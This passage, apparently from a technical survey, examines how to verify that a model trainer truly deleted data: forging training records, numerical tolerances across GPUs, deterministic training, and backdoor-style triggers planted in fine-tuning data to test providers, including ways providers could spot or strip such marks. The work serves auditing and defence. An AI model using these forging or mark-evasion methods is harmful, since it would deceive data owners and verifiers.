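In general, forging and retraining take the same amount of compute when $M$ is the number of steps in an epoch divided by the number of examples to delete. Larger minibatches make close substitutes easier to find but leave fewer steps in an epoch, so the trainer can make fewer attempts before forging takes more compute than retraining. Saving up deletion requests and retraining once for all of them also reduces the temptation to cheat, because the compute needed for retraining barely changes while the compute needed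 for forging grows with every request.

For a large model trained in a single pass, forging a deletion can take less computation than retraining. If a run has 80,000 steps and a document appears in one of them, the trainer could try tens of thousands of candidates and still save computation. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) notes that a provider may also fake a deletion to keep its model useful. A provider with that motive may be willing to use more computation than retraining would take.

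### What the weights cannot show

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a claim about the algorithm the trainer ran. Their argument is strong when applied to finished weights but much weaker when applied to training records.

If the same weights can result from training with or without an example, inspecting the weights cannot settle which happened. This is a serious problem for any definition that counts a model as unlearned when its weights are close to those of some retrained model, because the owner could satisfy it without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues compare unlearning to differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people in a dataset, which also applies to the program that analyses the data rather than to any one output.

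A model's weights may not determine what a correct deletion would produce. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. They show that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different results after the same examples are deleted. For example, a model that stores only the largest number in its data would store 9 whether it was trained on 9 and 8 or on 9 and 2. Deleting the 9 should leave 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, but no one can tell from the stored 9 which case applies.

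The order of training stages also affects the result of unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment on language models that had gone through the same training stages in different orders. After the same kind of unlearning, the loss of accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders. The unlearning methods used only gradients on the data to be forgotten, so they could not adjust for the training history. The unlearning algorithm alone therefore does not determine the outcome, and the verifier also needs to know how the trainer produced the original model.

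One reply to Thudi and colleagues is that a single set of weights is the wrong thing to examine. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that the formal definition compares distributions of models, so finding one model that two procedures could both reach does not contradict it.

Thudi and colleagues anticipated this. If a forging map exists, a trainer could skew how it samples minibatches from the smaller dataset so that the whole distribution of checkpoints matches the one from the full dataset. But nobody agreed to that sampling procedure. The definition still works if it specifies how the trainer picks minibatches as well as which data are allowed, but it is then a definition of an algorithm, so the two positions are closer than they look.

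*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024) makes a related objection, that weights from honest retraining remain valid even if a forger could have arrived at the same ones. That is right, but the verifier still has to find out whether the weights came from retraining or forgery. More usefully, the paper warns that a trainer can carry out an approximate method faithfully and still leave traces of the data, because the method was not designed to remove everything. Amnesiac machine learning is an example, so proof that a trainer subtracted the right 10 updates would not be proof of deletion. Thudi and colleagues therefore ask for both evidence that the trainer followed the procedure and an argument that the procedure removes the data's effect.

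### What a record can show

These results leave open whether a more constrained record could establish a deletion. The theorems assume unusually permissive records: the trainer may list any minibatch at any step, nobody has committed to anything, and the verifier sees only the new record. Thudi and colleagues say that future work could restrict the order of the data. They think it would be difficult to constrain training enough to make forging impossible, but they don't say that it can't be done.

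Counting how often each example appears in an epoch helps a verifier check a deletion claim. An honest epoch uses each of the 59,999 remaining examples once. If the trainer replaces the deleted example in a minibatch with another from the dataset, the replacement will appear twice in the epoch. To hide the repetition, the trainer would have to rearrange other minibatches and forge those steps as well. Alternatively, the trainer could leave the place empty and hope that the resulting discrepancy falls within the tolerance.

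Preventing the trainer from choosing the minibatches is a much stronger restriction. A trainer who can choose has about $10^{320}$ ways to pick 100 examples from 59,999. If publicly verifiable randomness sets the order, as Wang and colleagues propose, each epoch has only 600 minibatches, none of them chosen by the trainer. They acknowledge that this doesn't address near-duplicates of the deleted example, which would be in the dataset regardless of the order. They propose that the trainer prove, before each update, whether any example in the minibatch has a gradient very close to that of the deleted one. How to handle a match is unresolved, because the matching example may belong to someone else who wants it kept.

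A verifier who also holds the earlier record can test the claim more directly by comparing the old and new checkpoints. In a forged deletion, all 61 are identical, even though the old record lists the person's example in 10 steps and the new one lists it in none. If the trainer had honestly retrained with the old seed, at most 6 should match, because the runs should separate once the example first appears in the old run, somewhere in the first 600 steps. On ordinary hardware, rounding differences would separate the runs even if the data were the same.

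Thudi and colleagues considered forbidding trainers to alter a record but dismissed the idea, because a trainer could create a new record that forges the old one. Their objection holds only if the verifier looks at the new record alone, since a verifier who keeps both can detect the forgery from the copied checkpoints.

A trainer might alter every checkpoint slightly to avoid an exact match, so the verifier should measure the distance between checkpoints instead of just comparing hashes. Rearranging hidden units can make equivalent models look far apart in weight space, so the verifier should also compare how the two models behave, or require starting weights generated from a committed seed. A verifier with access to both models can also compare their internal activity, as *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* does, on the deleted examples and on similar examples that the trainer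 kept. This helps separate the effect of a deletion from general drift.

Comparing records catches a trainer who skipped the retraining, but not one who did a new run that secretly included the person's example and then falsified the 10 steps that used it. The new checkpoints would differ from the old ones, as they would after honest retraining. Cheating this way saves no computation, so a trainer has little reason to do it for one example in 60,000, but might do it to keep a publisher's entire archive. The verifier's best protection in that case is again an order of examples that the trainer could not choose.

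### Committing to the earlier record

The comparison works only if the earlier record is genuine. Without a commitment made before the deletion request, a trainer can wait for the request and then invent an "earlier" record with different checkpoints. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a suitable ledger for making such commitments. After each step or checkpoint, the trainer records the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the minibatch, some test results and a commitment to the weights. The entries are linked by a chain of hashes, as in Liu and Sharma's certificate, so a verifier who holds only the last hash can tell whether the trainer has since rewritten any of the 10 relevant entries.

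The trainer may instead deny that it ever used the example, in which case there is nothing to delete. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) builds on forging to show how a trainer could support this denial with a record that passes verification, and reports that trainers can produce such records efficiently. Only a commitment made before the first training step rules this out, because a trainer who commits after training, even before any dispute, could commit to a forged record.

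Two replies to Thudi and colleagues therefore require evidence about the original model as well as the new one. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that a deletion proof means little unless the trainer has also proved that the earlier model learned from the record in question. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, split the process into two phases:

1. In the setup phase, the data owner submits data along with a digest (a short fingerprint) of them. The provider trains the original model, publishes its digest, and proves that this model is the one answering the owner's test queries.
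2. In the deletion phase, the provider retrains the affected parts without the example and publishes the digest of the new model. It must then prove that the new model came from the agreed procedure and that it answers later queries.

The proofs about queries are meant to catch a provider that submits an honest record for one model but keeps serving another to customers. Weng and colleagues rely on protected hardware to tie the digests to the computation and to the model being served.

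The trainer could also put the example back later. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore require the trainer to prove after every update that the deleted example is still absent. Their check relies on an identifier attached to each example, so a trainer could pass it by inventing a new user and submitting the same data under that user's name. They leave this problem open because an honest user might have the same data.

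A trainer who stores the old checkpoints for a future audit is storing part of what the person wanted removed, because those checkpoints came from training on the person's example. The verifier should make the comparison soon after the retraining and then let the trainer erase the checkpoints, leaving only the hashes. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) proposes a similar split for models that many participants train together, with hashes on a blockchain and the encrypted model updates stored elsewhere. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a deletion must lead either to updated proofs or to a controlled withdrawal of the old model's proofs. Otherwise the trainer would still hold a valid proof for a model it has promised to retire.

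## Choosing how much numerical error to accept

When a rerun differs slightly from a saved checkpoint, the verifier has to decide whether rounding explains the gap or the trainer changed the data. Thudi and colleagues' forged steps for LeNet-5 produced a gap of about $10^{-6}$, which a verifier would reject with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ and accept with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. Either tolerance could be right for that network, because rerunning honest training gives errors from zero to more than $10^{-5}$, depending on the chips and the number format.

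### Why honest runs differ

Honest reruns differ mainly because GPUs round as they add, and add the terms of long sums in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that the order depends partly on how many processing units a GPU has and partly on memory delays, which affect the order in which partial results arrive.

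The order can vary even on a single GPU. Suliman and colleagues attribute this to auto-tuning, in which the software times several routines just before a run and picks the fastest. Donaghy and colleagues describe two other differences, unrelated to order. Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two. Apple GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, while NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default.

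Deterministic settings turn off auto-tuning and restrict the software to routines that add numbers in a repeatable order, so one machine gives the same result every time. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) confirms this by comparing hashes of models from separate runs on the same hardware. It reports that the global setting in PyTorch, a training framework, adds 20–30% to training time, while a hand-written replacement for the one operation that made results vary adds about 1%.

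Deterministic settings don't make different types of GPU produce the same results. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three types of GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and got three different models, with accuracies from 89.9% to 90.7%.

### Whether to demand zero error

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proofs that particular training steps cannot be forged. It gives conditions that a verifier can check efficiently at a saved checkpoint. If they hold, no other set of examples produces exactly the same update. In a talk on the paper, Baluta compares this property to the collision resistance of a hash function and suggests that courts could use the test when artists sue over the use of their work in training.

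Linear independence shows how such a condition can work. Suppose that, at some checkpoint, no example's gradient is a weighted sum of the others. Two different minibatches of 100 then can't have the same average gradient, because if they did, at least one example's gradient would be a weighted sum of the others. The LeNet that Suliman and colleagues tested has 61,706 weights, which is just enough that 60,000 gradients can be independent.

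The conditions held at every checkpoint that Baluta and colleagues sampled, including checkpoints that earlier methods had judged forgeable. The two results are compatible because the earlier work counted a near match as a forgery, while Baluta and colleagues required an exact match. They defend the stricter definition by showing that small errors grow during training until the final models clearly differ. This growth helps only if the verifier reruns several steps beyond the forged one, and rounding errors from honest training also grow over those steps.

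Suliman and colleagues describe an opposing view that a verifier with the original seeds, software and hardware should get zero error, so any error points to foul play. They agree that zero error is achievable under those conditions and may be necessary for something like a medical model. But they object that a verifier often doesn't have the original hardware, and then even an honest record will show some error.

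I think Suliman and colleagues are right about most disputes.

Requiring zero numerical error is fair only if the trainer used deterministic settings on hardware that the verifier can still get. A company may have replaced its machines by the time a court asks for a rerun.

### Measured honest and forged errors

Suliman and colleagues use a game to test whether a forgery can pass for rounding error. The verifier trains a model, saves every checkpoint and minibatch, and then picks a step at random. The forger sees the whole record and must supply a different minibatch for that step, made only of valid examples (for instance, images with pixel values between 0 and 255). The verifier reruns the step with that minibatch on its own hardware and accepts it if the result is within ε of the saved checkpoint. Faking a real deletion is harder than winning this game, because the forger has to succeed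 at every step that used the deleted example.

They used four small models: a network with 1,601 weights for census data, LeNet for handwritten digits (MNIST), a transformer with about 660,000 weights for film reviews, and VGGmini, with 5.7 million weights, for CIFAR-10 images. They reran each checkpoint ten times and reported the largest error. In 32-bit training, no error from an honest rerun exceeded about $10^{-6}$. Changing the minibatch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten, and larger models did not have consistently larger errors.

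The hardware had a larger effect. For LeNet, the largest error was about $10^{-8}$ on the same GPU and $10^{-7}$ between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. Deterministic settings reduced the same-GPU error to zero but raised the error between the two GPUs to $10^{-6}$. Suliman and colleagues decline to explain such differences because NVIDIA's GPU software is closed source.

The number format mattered most. The 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16 keep 10 and 7 bits of a number's fraction, so bfloat16 rounds eight times more coarsely. Switching from float16 to bfloat16 raised the largest honest error by about the same factor, from $9.0 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for LeNet and from $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ for VGGmini.

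Suliman and colleagues then ran the published forging attacks. When the forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the forging error was at least four orders of magnitude above the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training, and two orders above it in bfloat16. A verifier who had measured honest error would easily catch these forgeries.

Replacing one example was much easier. In 32-bit training with minibatches of 2,000, the forging error was one to nearly five orders of magnitude above honest error. In bfloat16 with minibatches of 100, it was either about the same as honest error or one order of magnitude above it. Suliman and colleagues conclude that current attacks are detectable, but the bfloat16 result doesn't support such a general conclusion, since it covers the case where a person asks for one example to be removed.

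### Why one example is easier to replace

If the forger replaces example $x$ with $\tilde{x}$ and leaves the rest of the minibatch alone, the step formula gives the forging error directly:

$$\lVert \tilde{w}_{t+1} - w_{t+1} \rVert = \frac{\eta}{b}\,\lVert \nabla L(w_t; x) - \nabla L(w_t; \tilde{x}) \rVert$$

To pass, the two gradients must lie within $\varepsilon b / \eta$ of each other. Suliman and colleagues used a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, so with minibatches of size $b = 100$ the limit is 10,000 times the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The table shows the limit if the verifier sets $\varepsilon$ equal to the largest honest error for LeNet.

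| Honest rerun of LeNet | Largest honest error | How close the two gradients must be |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, same GPU, deterministic | 0 | Identical |
| 32-bit, same GPU, ordinary settings | $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 |
| 32-bit, two GPU types, ordinary settings | $10^{-7}$ | 0.001 |
| 32-bit, two GPU types, deterministic | $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |
| float16 | $9.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.09 |
| bfloat16 | $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.66 |

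In the bfloat16 row, any two examples whose gradients are both shorter than 0.33 can replace each other. An example that the model already fits well has a short gradient, whatever it depicts. This agrees with Suliman and colleagues' observation that forging error rose and fell with the model's loss on the example and had no visible connection with how similar the images looked.

The formula also shows that a lower learning rate helps the forger. Fang and colleagues' scaled tolerance accounts for this, but their loosest limit would still let a forger replace one example in 100.

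The link with loss also suggests checking the early steps of training, when the model fits most examples badly and good substitutes are scarce. In the 6,000-step run, the person's example appears once in the first epoch, which is 600 steps long. Rerunning that epoch would take a tenth of the computation of retraining and would certainly include one of the ten forged steps, probably the hardest to forge.

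### What this implies for large models

None of these experiments measured forging on a large language model, so the implications for such models are inference. Several things seem to favour the forger. Large models commonly train in bfloat16 or coarser formats. Their minibatches are also large. Each step of Open-1B used about 4.7 million tokens, or 1,152 sequences, so a document that fills one sequence contributes less than a thousandth of the average gradient. Checkpoints may be 100 steps or more apart, so honest numerical errors have time to grow.

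Spreading the work over many GPUs adds more variation. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, ran the same 8-billion-weight model on four GPUs instead of two. The switch changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in bfloat16.

A tolerance test on ordinary hardware probably can't show whether a large developer removed one document. It has a better chance of showing whether a developer removed a publisher's archive that filled whole minibatches, since forgeries in that case stood out even in bfloat16. Both guesses are extrapolated from models with at most 5.7 million weights, trained with a simple update rule. Most large models use Adam, which calculates updates differently.

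### Forgeries that match exactly

A forger who found a different minibatch with exactly the same gradient would pass at any tolerance an honest trainer could pass. Suliman and colleagues looked for such minibatches in fully connected networks, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

They prove that an exact match is impossible with a minibatch of one example. The gradient for the first layer's bias terms is an error signal $\delta$, and the gradient for its weights is the input $x$ multiplied by $\delta$. Anyone who has both gradients can recover $x$, as long as $\delta$ isn't zero, so two different inputs can't share a gradient.

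Larger minibatches leave more freedom. Suppose each example consists of $d$ numbers and the first hidden layer has $d_1$ units. The forger can change $db$ numbers, and keeping the gradient the same imposes $d_1(d+b)$ equations. Whenever

$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many altered minibatches have the same gradient. For MNIST images of 784 pixels, a minibatch of 32 and 8 hidden units, the two sides are 25,088 and 6,528, so the forger succeeds. With a minibatch of 100 and 100 hidden units they are 78,400 and 88,400, and the argument no longer guarantees a solution.

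The altered images generally contain pixel values that no real image has, and rounding them to valid values would usually spoil the match. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient method for finding a valid solution and conjecture that no such method exists, even for very simple models. A verifier should therefore check that every example is in a valid format before rerunning anything.

### How rare a good substitute is

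In *The Measure of Deception* (2025), Dixit, Hui and Saab ask how much of the space of possible examples would deceive a verifier with a given tolerance. For a target example $x^*$, they define the forging set as every example whose gradient lies within ε of the target's:

$$F_\varepsilon = \{\, \tilde{x} : \lVert \nabla L(w; \tilde{x}) - \nabla L(w; x^*) \rVert \leq \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here ε applies to gradients instead of weights. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of this set shrinks in proportion to ε, and in proportion to $\varepsilon^d$ once ε is small enough. For a much wider class of models, they prove a bound of order

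$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on its gradient. In linear regression, $r$ is 2. If it were also 2 for MNIST images, the exponent would be 391, and a tolerance ten times smaller would shrink the bound by a factor of $10^{391}$. The bound has the same form for minibatches.

These results assume that the loss changes smoothly with the data, at least almost everywhere, and that ε is small. Dixit and colleagues also assume that the data don't bunch together in a tiny part of the space, so that a small volume implies a small probability. Real photographs arguably bunch together, since most random arrangements of pixels look like static. Text consists of separate tokens, so volume doesn't directly apply to it.

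One of their examples shows how much $r$ matters. They construct a loss in which an example's influence on the gradient fades as the example moves away from the origin. Any two points far from the origin then have almost the same gradient, however far apart they are, so the forging set is enormous. Examples that a trained network fits well may behave similarly, which would explain why Suliman and colleagues found some of them easy to replace even though substitutes are rare in theory.

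Dixit and colleagues suggest that verifiers could detect forgery by testing whether the listed minibatches look statistically unusual. This could expose manufactured examples, but it would do little against a trainer who picks substitutes from the real dataset.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by having the trainer record its rounding decisions. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding erases nearly all of them.

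Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, a trainer who gets 2.4999 rounds to 2, while an auditor who gets 2.5001 would round to 3. The trainer therefore logs "down", and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

Copying every rounding decision would create new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's decision to round down would get 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its result is far enough from the nearest rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore".

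With this method, fully training ResNet-50 and fine-tuning GPT-2 produced identical models across all pairs of three NVIDIA GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For ResNet-50, the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step, out of about 456 million logged values.

The trainer can't tell in advance which 25 will matter, so it has to store them all. After compression, the log takes more than 90 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and about 20 for GPT-2. Over 100 epochs of 782 steps each, the ResNet-50 log would take more than 7 terabytes, about as much as saving the model's 23 million weights at every step. The method saves more space for GPT-2, whose weights greatly outnumber the logged values.

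A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the log. If it knows the auditor's GPU and finds $n$ results close to a boundary, it can choose among $2^n$ models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, because all of those models still come from the agreed data and settings. An auditor should still count the corrections it makes, since an unusually large number would suggest that the trainer is steering the result.

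### Training that matches to the last bit

Newer systems make the arithmetic itself agree across chips, so the trainer needs no rounding log. They differ greatly in cost.

| System | What gives identical results | Number format | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's deterministic setting | Repeated runs on the same hardware | Any | 20–30% more time |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 32-bit | 20–40% more time for the trainer, plus the log |
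| Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs | Mostly 8-bit | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as optimised bfloat16 training |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with the work split in different ways | 4-bit | 11.8–60.5% more time than ordinary 4-bit training, for larger inputs |

Donaghy and colleagues make different chips agree by having them all follow the same rules, including those of the least capable chip. For example, because Apple GPUs turn tiny numbers into zero, the other chips must do so too. They used the 8-bit format partly to save time, since a bfloat16 version ran about 12 times slower than optimised software on a single machine. The format also made the model slightly worse, with a loss about 0.2 higher than a bfloat16 version's after 400 billion tokens.

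Rhyner and colleagues avoid rounding instead of standardising it. In their 4-bit format, every product in a sum is a whole number of some common unit. A 32-bit total can hold every whole number up to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, exactly. If the sizes of the products, ignoring their signs, add up to less than $2^{24}$ of these units, the chip never has to round, and adding the products in any order gives the same answer. A quick check confirms this for many sums. The system recomputes the rest exactly or sends them straight to exact routines. An 8-billion-weight model, much larger than Open-1B, stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs for 200 steps, though this is a short test.

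Leading developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training, such as finding bugs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic end to end. If such systems become common, verifiers with the right hardware could demand zero error from large developers too.

Even an exact match proves little if the verifier compares only low-precision weights. Bfloat16 has no number between 1 and about 1.008, so a weight of 1 rounds back to 1 whether an update adds 0.001 or an update from different data adds 0.002. The verifier should also compare the optimizer state and any higher-precision copy of the weights.

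### Setting the tolerance

Suppose an honest trainer used a Tesla V100 and the verifier owns an RTX 4090. The verifier trains LeNet on its own card, finds an error of $10^{-8}$ and makes that the tolerance. The honest record then misses by $10^{-7}$, or by $10^{-6}$ if both sides took the trouble to use deterministic settings, and the verifier rejects it. Suliman and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to choose a tolerance. A verifier can reduce the risk with the following procedure:

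1. Have the trainer declare its chips, software versions, number format and settings, before training if possible. A trainer who can name the chips afterwards may pick whichever type justifies the loosest tolerance.
2. If the trainer used deterministic settings and the same hardware and software are available, set the tolerance to zero.
3. Otherwise, train a reference model on the trainer's type of chip and rerun it on the verifier's. Use stretches as long as those in the record, from every stage of training.
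4. Forge the reference record with the best known attacks, replacing as much data as the suspected lie would require.
5. Set the tolerance above the honest errors and below the forging errors. If the two overlap, no tolerance will work, and the verifier needs exact reproduction or other evidence.
6. Test the tolerance on honest runs that played no part in setting it.

*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) gives some guidance on the safety margin, although it checked models' answers rather than training steps. For each operation in a model, it measured the differences between four GPU types and set the limit at three times the largest difference between any pair. There were no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Attackers who stayed within these limits never changed a model's answer.

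Theoretical worst-case limits were far too loose. For a sum of 10,000 terms, the worst case is about 10,000 rounding units, but a limit of about 400 units holds at least 99.93% of the time because rounding errors partly cancel. When Yao and colleagues used worst-case limits, attackers changed 15% to 59% of the language model BERT-large's answers, depending on the target.

With the same margin of three, the tolerance for the V100 trainer would be $3 \times 10^{-7}$ under ordinary settings. The trainer passes, and forgeries of whole minibatches fail because they miss by roughly $10^{-4}$ or more. To replace one example in 100, a forger would need a substitute whose gradient is within 0.003 of the original's. In bfloat16, the same margin would allow the two gradients to differ by about 2, so the verifier should not certify the deletion of a single example on that evidence.

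If a record fails narrowly, the verifier should rerun the failed stretch on a V100 before accusing anyone. Renting one for an afternoon costs little, and an honest trainer's error should then fall back to about $10^{-8}$.

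## Testing the finished model instead of the record

The checks described so far need a training record, which a trainer may refuse to share or may never have kept. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only its answers. Someone with only this access can plant distinctive data before training and look for their effect afterwards, or look for traces of ordinary, unmarked data.

### Marking data to show that training took place

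Many companies sell fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on the customer's data. Zhang, Pal and colleagues, in *vTune*, worry about a provider that saves money by returning the original model unchanged, altering its weights at random, or training on only part of the data. Their customer plants a backdoor in the dataset:

1. The customer copies a few examples from the dataset, about 0.5% of its size in the main experiments.
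2. A language model generates two unusual phrases. The trigger goes at the end of each copied question, and the signature goes at the start of each copied answer.
3. The customer shuffles the marked examples into the dataset and sends it to the provider.
4. After training, the customer asks about ten questions that contain the trigger and counts the answers that begin with the signature.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on seven datasets and models with 2 to 13 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the models had almost no chance of producing the signatures. In the two smaller models, honest fine-tuning made the signature appear in at least 60% of answers to marked questions, except for one model trained on Japanese news summaries, which produced it in 36%. The test also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the customer never sees the weights. In a workshop paper of the same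 name, Zhang, Potti and Goldblum (2024) put the typical cost at $1 to $3.

They calculate that a provider that had not trained on the data would pass with probability around $10^{-40}$. That figure is much too small because it treats each answer as a separate guess. All the marked examples share one signature, so a provider that guessed it once could use it in every answer. If the best guess had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the provider would pass one time in a million, however many questions the customer asked.

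That risk is still small, and partial training is a bigger one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if 50 of 10,000 examples are marked and 25 are needed to pass, a provider would have to train on about 35% of the data to have even a 1% chance of including enough marked examples. But in another of their experiments, five marked examples were enough to teach a model to give the signature every time. A random tenth of the dataset contains five on average, so a provider could probably skip most of the training and still pass.

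The test also can't show how long the provider trained, which fine-tuning method it used, or whether it started from the model the customer asked for.

### Subtler marks in published text

An author who publishes text may not know who will train on it, and may later want to find out whether anyone did. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) uses marks made of invisible characters, each with a cue and a reply. The author receives $K$ marks, commits to one, and puts only that one in the text. An auditor later gives the suspect model all $K$ cues and ranks the marks by how often the model produces the right reply.

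If the model never trained on the text, the published mark has no advantage over the unused ones, so the chance that it ranks among the top $k$ of $K$ marks is at most $k/K$. With 100 marks and a rule that the published one must come first, the test falsely accuses an innocent trainer at most 1% of the time. Without the commitment, a dishonest author could test all the marks and claim to have published whichever did best. A trainer that strips invisible characters while cleaning its data would remove the mark, perhaps without knowing it was there.

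Rewriting the text leaves a mark that is harder to remove. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), a secret key guides the choice among natural wordings, and the auditor looks for statistical traces of the key in the model's answers. The auditor counts only the places where the model had many plausible next words, because a word with no plausible alternative reveals nothing about the key. The test detected that fine-tuned models from three families had been trained on marked data, even after further training on large amounts of unmarked text. It works less well when the answers are short or predictable.

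*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports detection at the 1% significance level when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. Both results concern fine-tuning and may not extend to a model's original training. For Open-1B, 5% of the training data would be about 22 billion tokens, far more than any author has written.

### Marking data to check a deletion

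The same kind of mark can test a deletion claim, except that the owner now wants the model's response to the mark to disappear. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020), each participant chooses a target label and a private trigger, such as four pixels set to a fixed value. The participant adds the trigger to some of their own images, changes those images' labels to the target, and contributes them for training. After asking for deletion, the participant sends the model new images with the trigger. If the model often returns the target label, that suggests the provider kept the data.

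A marked image gets the target label with probability $p$ if the provider kept the data and $q$ if it deleted them. The participant can estimate $p$ by querying the model just before requesting deletion, which also confirms that the model learned the mark. The participant can estimate $q$ by trying a trigger that nobody contributed.

The participant then sends $n$ marked images and rejects the deletion claim if at least $k$ of them get the target label. If the queries are independent, the two error rates are

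$$\Pr[\text{false accusation}] = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

$$\Pr[\text{false acceptance}] = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

Sommer and colleagues illustrate the test with $n = 5$, $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.8$. Suppose the participant rejects the claim at three or more target labels. A provider that kept the data escapes if it produces none, one or two:

$$0.2^5 + 5(0.8)(0.2)^4 + 10(0.8)^2(0.2)^3 = 0.0003 + 0.0064 + 0.0512 \approx 0.058$$

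So the participant would accept a false claim about 6% of the time. Other rules give different errors:

| Queries | Target labels needed to reject the claim | False accusation | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.05% | About 1 in 200 million |

With only five queries, reducing false accusations against honest providers lets more dishonest ones escape detection. Thirty queries make both error rates small and require almost no resources.

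In the main experiments, 5% of the contributors marked half of their data. On CIFAR-10, the model gave marked images the target label 96% of the time if the provider had kept the data and 8% of the time if it had not. The model's overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

Results varied between participants, which the averages don't show. A few participants whose data had not been used in training still saw their target label often, probably because someone else had chosen a similar trigger, and they would have accused an honest provider. Sommer and colleagues suggest that participants pool their results. On CIFAR-10, the test had a 3.8% chance of missing its target of at most one false acceptance in 1,000 when one participant acted alone. With three participants, that chance fell below 1 in 100,000.

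Xue and colleagues describe a similar test for language models called WaterDrum. The data owner uses a private key to embed a watermark in the text and later checks whether the watermark has disappeared from the model's answers.

None of this helps the person in the running example. Sommer and colleagues' method needs at least a few tens of examples per participant, all marked before training, and this person contributed only one unmarked example.

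### What the trainer must not recognise

Planted data work only if the trainer can't pick them out. A hired trainer that recognised the marked examples could train on those alone and pass the test. A provider facing a deletion request could pass by removing the marked examples and keeping the rest. Sommer and colleagues' participants mark only half of their data, so a pass wouldn't show whether the provider had deleted the other half.

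Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious patterns, and it found the marks only when they made up a tenth of a small dataset. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its failure is weak evidence about what a provider could find today. A simple search for repeated phrases was more worrying, because with the right phrase length it had to go through only 0.5% of the examples in the recipe dataset to reach part of the signature. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know the right length, but a provider can try several lengths.

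A provider can also try to remove backdoors without knowing which examples carry them. Sommer and colleagues tested a defence called Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patterns that push a model towards one label and then retrains the model to ignore them. On CIFAR-10, it cut the backdoors' success rate from 96% to 76%, but a participant could still easily distinguish this from deletion with 30 queries. A better defence could defeat the test, but the participant would notice before asking for deletion, because the trigger would already have stopped working.

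Marks that don't appear in the verifier's questions are harder for the provider to recognise. Xue and colleagues describe IndirectVerify, a method that alters one training example to change the model's prediction on another. The verifier asks only about the second example, whose predicted label should change if the provider has removed the altered one.

All these tests also assume that the provider answers the verifier's queries with the same model it uses for everyone else. Sommer and colleagues require participants to send queries anonymously, because a provider that knew who was asking could keep a special model for each person. Anonymity doesn't help if the provider can identify the sender from the content of the query.

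### Guessing whether an example was in the training data

Membership inference uses a model's response to an example to guess whether the example was in the training set, and it needs no planted data. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they have trained on, as in the memorization test on checkpoints, but an easy example has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. To allow for this, a verifier can train shadow models, which imitate the target model, and use them to learn how responses to training examples differ from responses to unseen ones.

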